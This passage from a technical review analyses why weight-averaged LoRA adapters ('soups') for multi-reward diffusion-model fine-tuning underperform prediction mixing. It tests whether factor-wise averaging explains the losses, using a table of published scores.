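They also tuned the larger SDXL on a single prompt, "an orange colored sandwich". The equal-weight average of the two adapters scored 0.27 on aesthetics, below either adapter alone (0.42 and 0.70) but above the base model (0.01). Averaging therefore lost much of the aesthetic improvement that both training runs had produced.

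Prediction mixing runs every tuned model at every step, so four rewards take about four times as much compute as one. The one-adapter-per-step method avoids this by running one randomly chosen adapter at each step. With two equally weighted adapters and 50 steps, each adapter typically runs for 25 steps, give or take three or four. Each step changes the image only slightly, so the combined effect is close to that of averaging the adapters' predictions at every step.

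This method also helps explain the soup's problem. It uses the same adapters, but the sampler applies each one it picks unaveraged and at full strength. The adapters therefore contained what was needed to satisfy both rewards, and averaging their weights lost it.

### Why the results disagree

Conflict between the rewards doesn't fully explain why some soups fail. The soup in the Diffusion Blend test failed even though training on either reward barely changed the other score. AlignProp's soup succeeded with aesthetics and compressibility, which do conflict. Cheng and colleagues tried a similar pair on the same base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with VILA as the aesthetic score. Their equal soup averaged 0.16 over the two rewards, compared with 0.59 for prediction mixing. Their study differed from AlignProp in training method, prompts and reward models, so something other than the type of reward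 probably caused the different results.

Offline training doesn't explain the successes either. The 2.2-billion-parameter model was trained offline, but AlignProp, MapReduce LoRA and the FLUX.2 runs all used training images from the model being tuned. *Rewarded soups* also reports that soups of language models that learned from their own outputs nearly matched models trained on weighted sums of the rewards. No one seems to have trained the same image model both ways and compared the soups.

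The ingredients of every soup shared a base model, the usual condition for linear mode connectivity, so the lack of a shared starting point can't explain the failure. Sharing some of the training as well has had mixed effects. In the FLUX.2 experiment, two checkpoints from one run made a worse soup than checkpoints from different runs, perhaps because they were too similar for averaging to add much. Repeated merging in MapReduce LoRA improved the results, but it both gave the adapters a longer shared history and shortened each separate round of training, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

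The size of the weight changes is a plausible cause, but mostly untested. To second order, the difference between averaging two adapters and averaging their predictions depends on how sharply the network's output curves as the weights move from one tuned model to the other. If the two weight changes are unrelated and equally large, the tuned models are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the base model, so the second-order error is typically about twice as large as when scaling one adapter by half. *Rewarded soups* likewise explains its results by arguing that averaging weights approximates averaging predictions when the models are close.

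The adapters averaged in AlignProp may have had similar weights. Its aesthetic model scored 7.13 in the averaging test but 8.94 after longer training elsewhere in the paper, which suggests that Prabhudesai and colleagues stopped training early for the test. But the FLUX.2 adapters were trained at 30 times the learning rate of the Diffusion Blend adapters, and averaging them still worked. Learning rates are a poor guide to how far the weights moved in such different models, and none of these papers reports how much the weights changed.

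The averaging method could also matter. Cheng and colleagues describe their soup as an average of the tuned models' parameters. This would be exact if they merged each adapter into the base weights first, but not if they averaged the stored factors. If the cross terms did nothing useful and reward rose in proportion to the weight change, averaging the factors would keep w² of the gain from an adapter with weight w, while exact averaging would keep w. The table compares these predictions with the fraction of each specialist's gain that the soups kept, calculated from the published scores.

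| Share of the adapter in the soup | Exact, w (%) | Factor-wise, w² (%) | ImageReward, colour prompts (%) | Aesthetics, colour prompts (%) | ImageReward, GenEval prompts (%) | Aesthetics, GenEval prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 16 | 16 | 24 | 29 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 64 | 68 | 61 | 70 | 67 |

The measured fractions are much closer to w² than to w. Factor-wise averaging would also explain why the averaged SDXL adapter lost aesthetic quality that both original adapters had gained, and why the shortfall grew with more rewards. With four adapters, each one's own contribution would be a sixteenth instead of a quarter.

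The fit is suggestive, but a reward that responds weakly to small weight changes and strongly to large ones would produce a similar pattern. On SDXL, the equal soup's ImageReward gain was also larger than the w² rule predicts. Factor-wise averaging did work for the FLUX.2 PickScore soup and apparently for AlignProp, perhaps because those adapters had more similar factors.

Two tests on the Diffusion Blend adapters would separate these explanations and take little compute. The first is to join the factors, which would produce an exact soup. A large improvement would mean that cross terms had caused the failure. The second is to run the ImageReward adapter alone at half scale and measure how much of its gain remains. If only about 16% remained, as in the soup, the soup's poor score would come from the adapter's weak response at half strength, not from interference between the two adapters.
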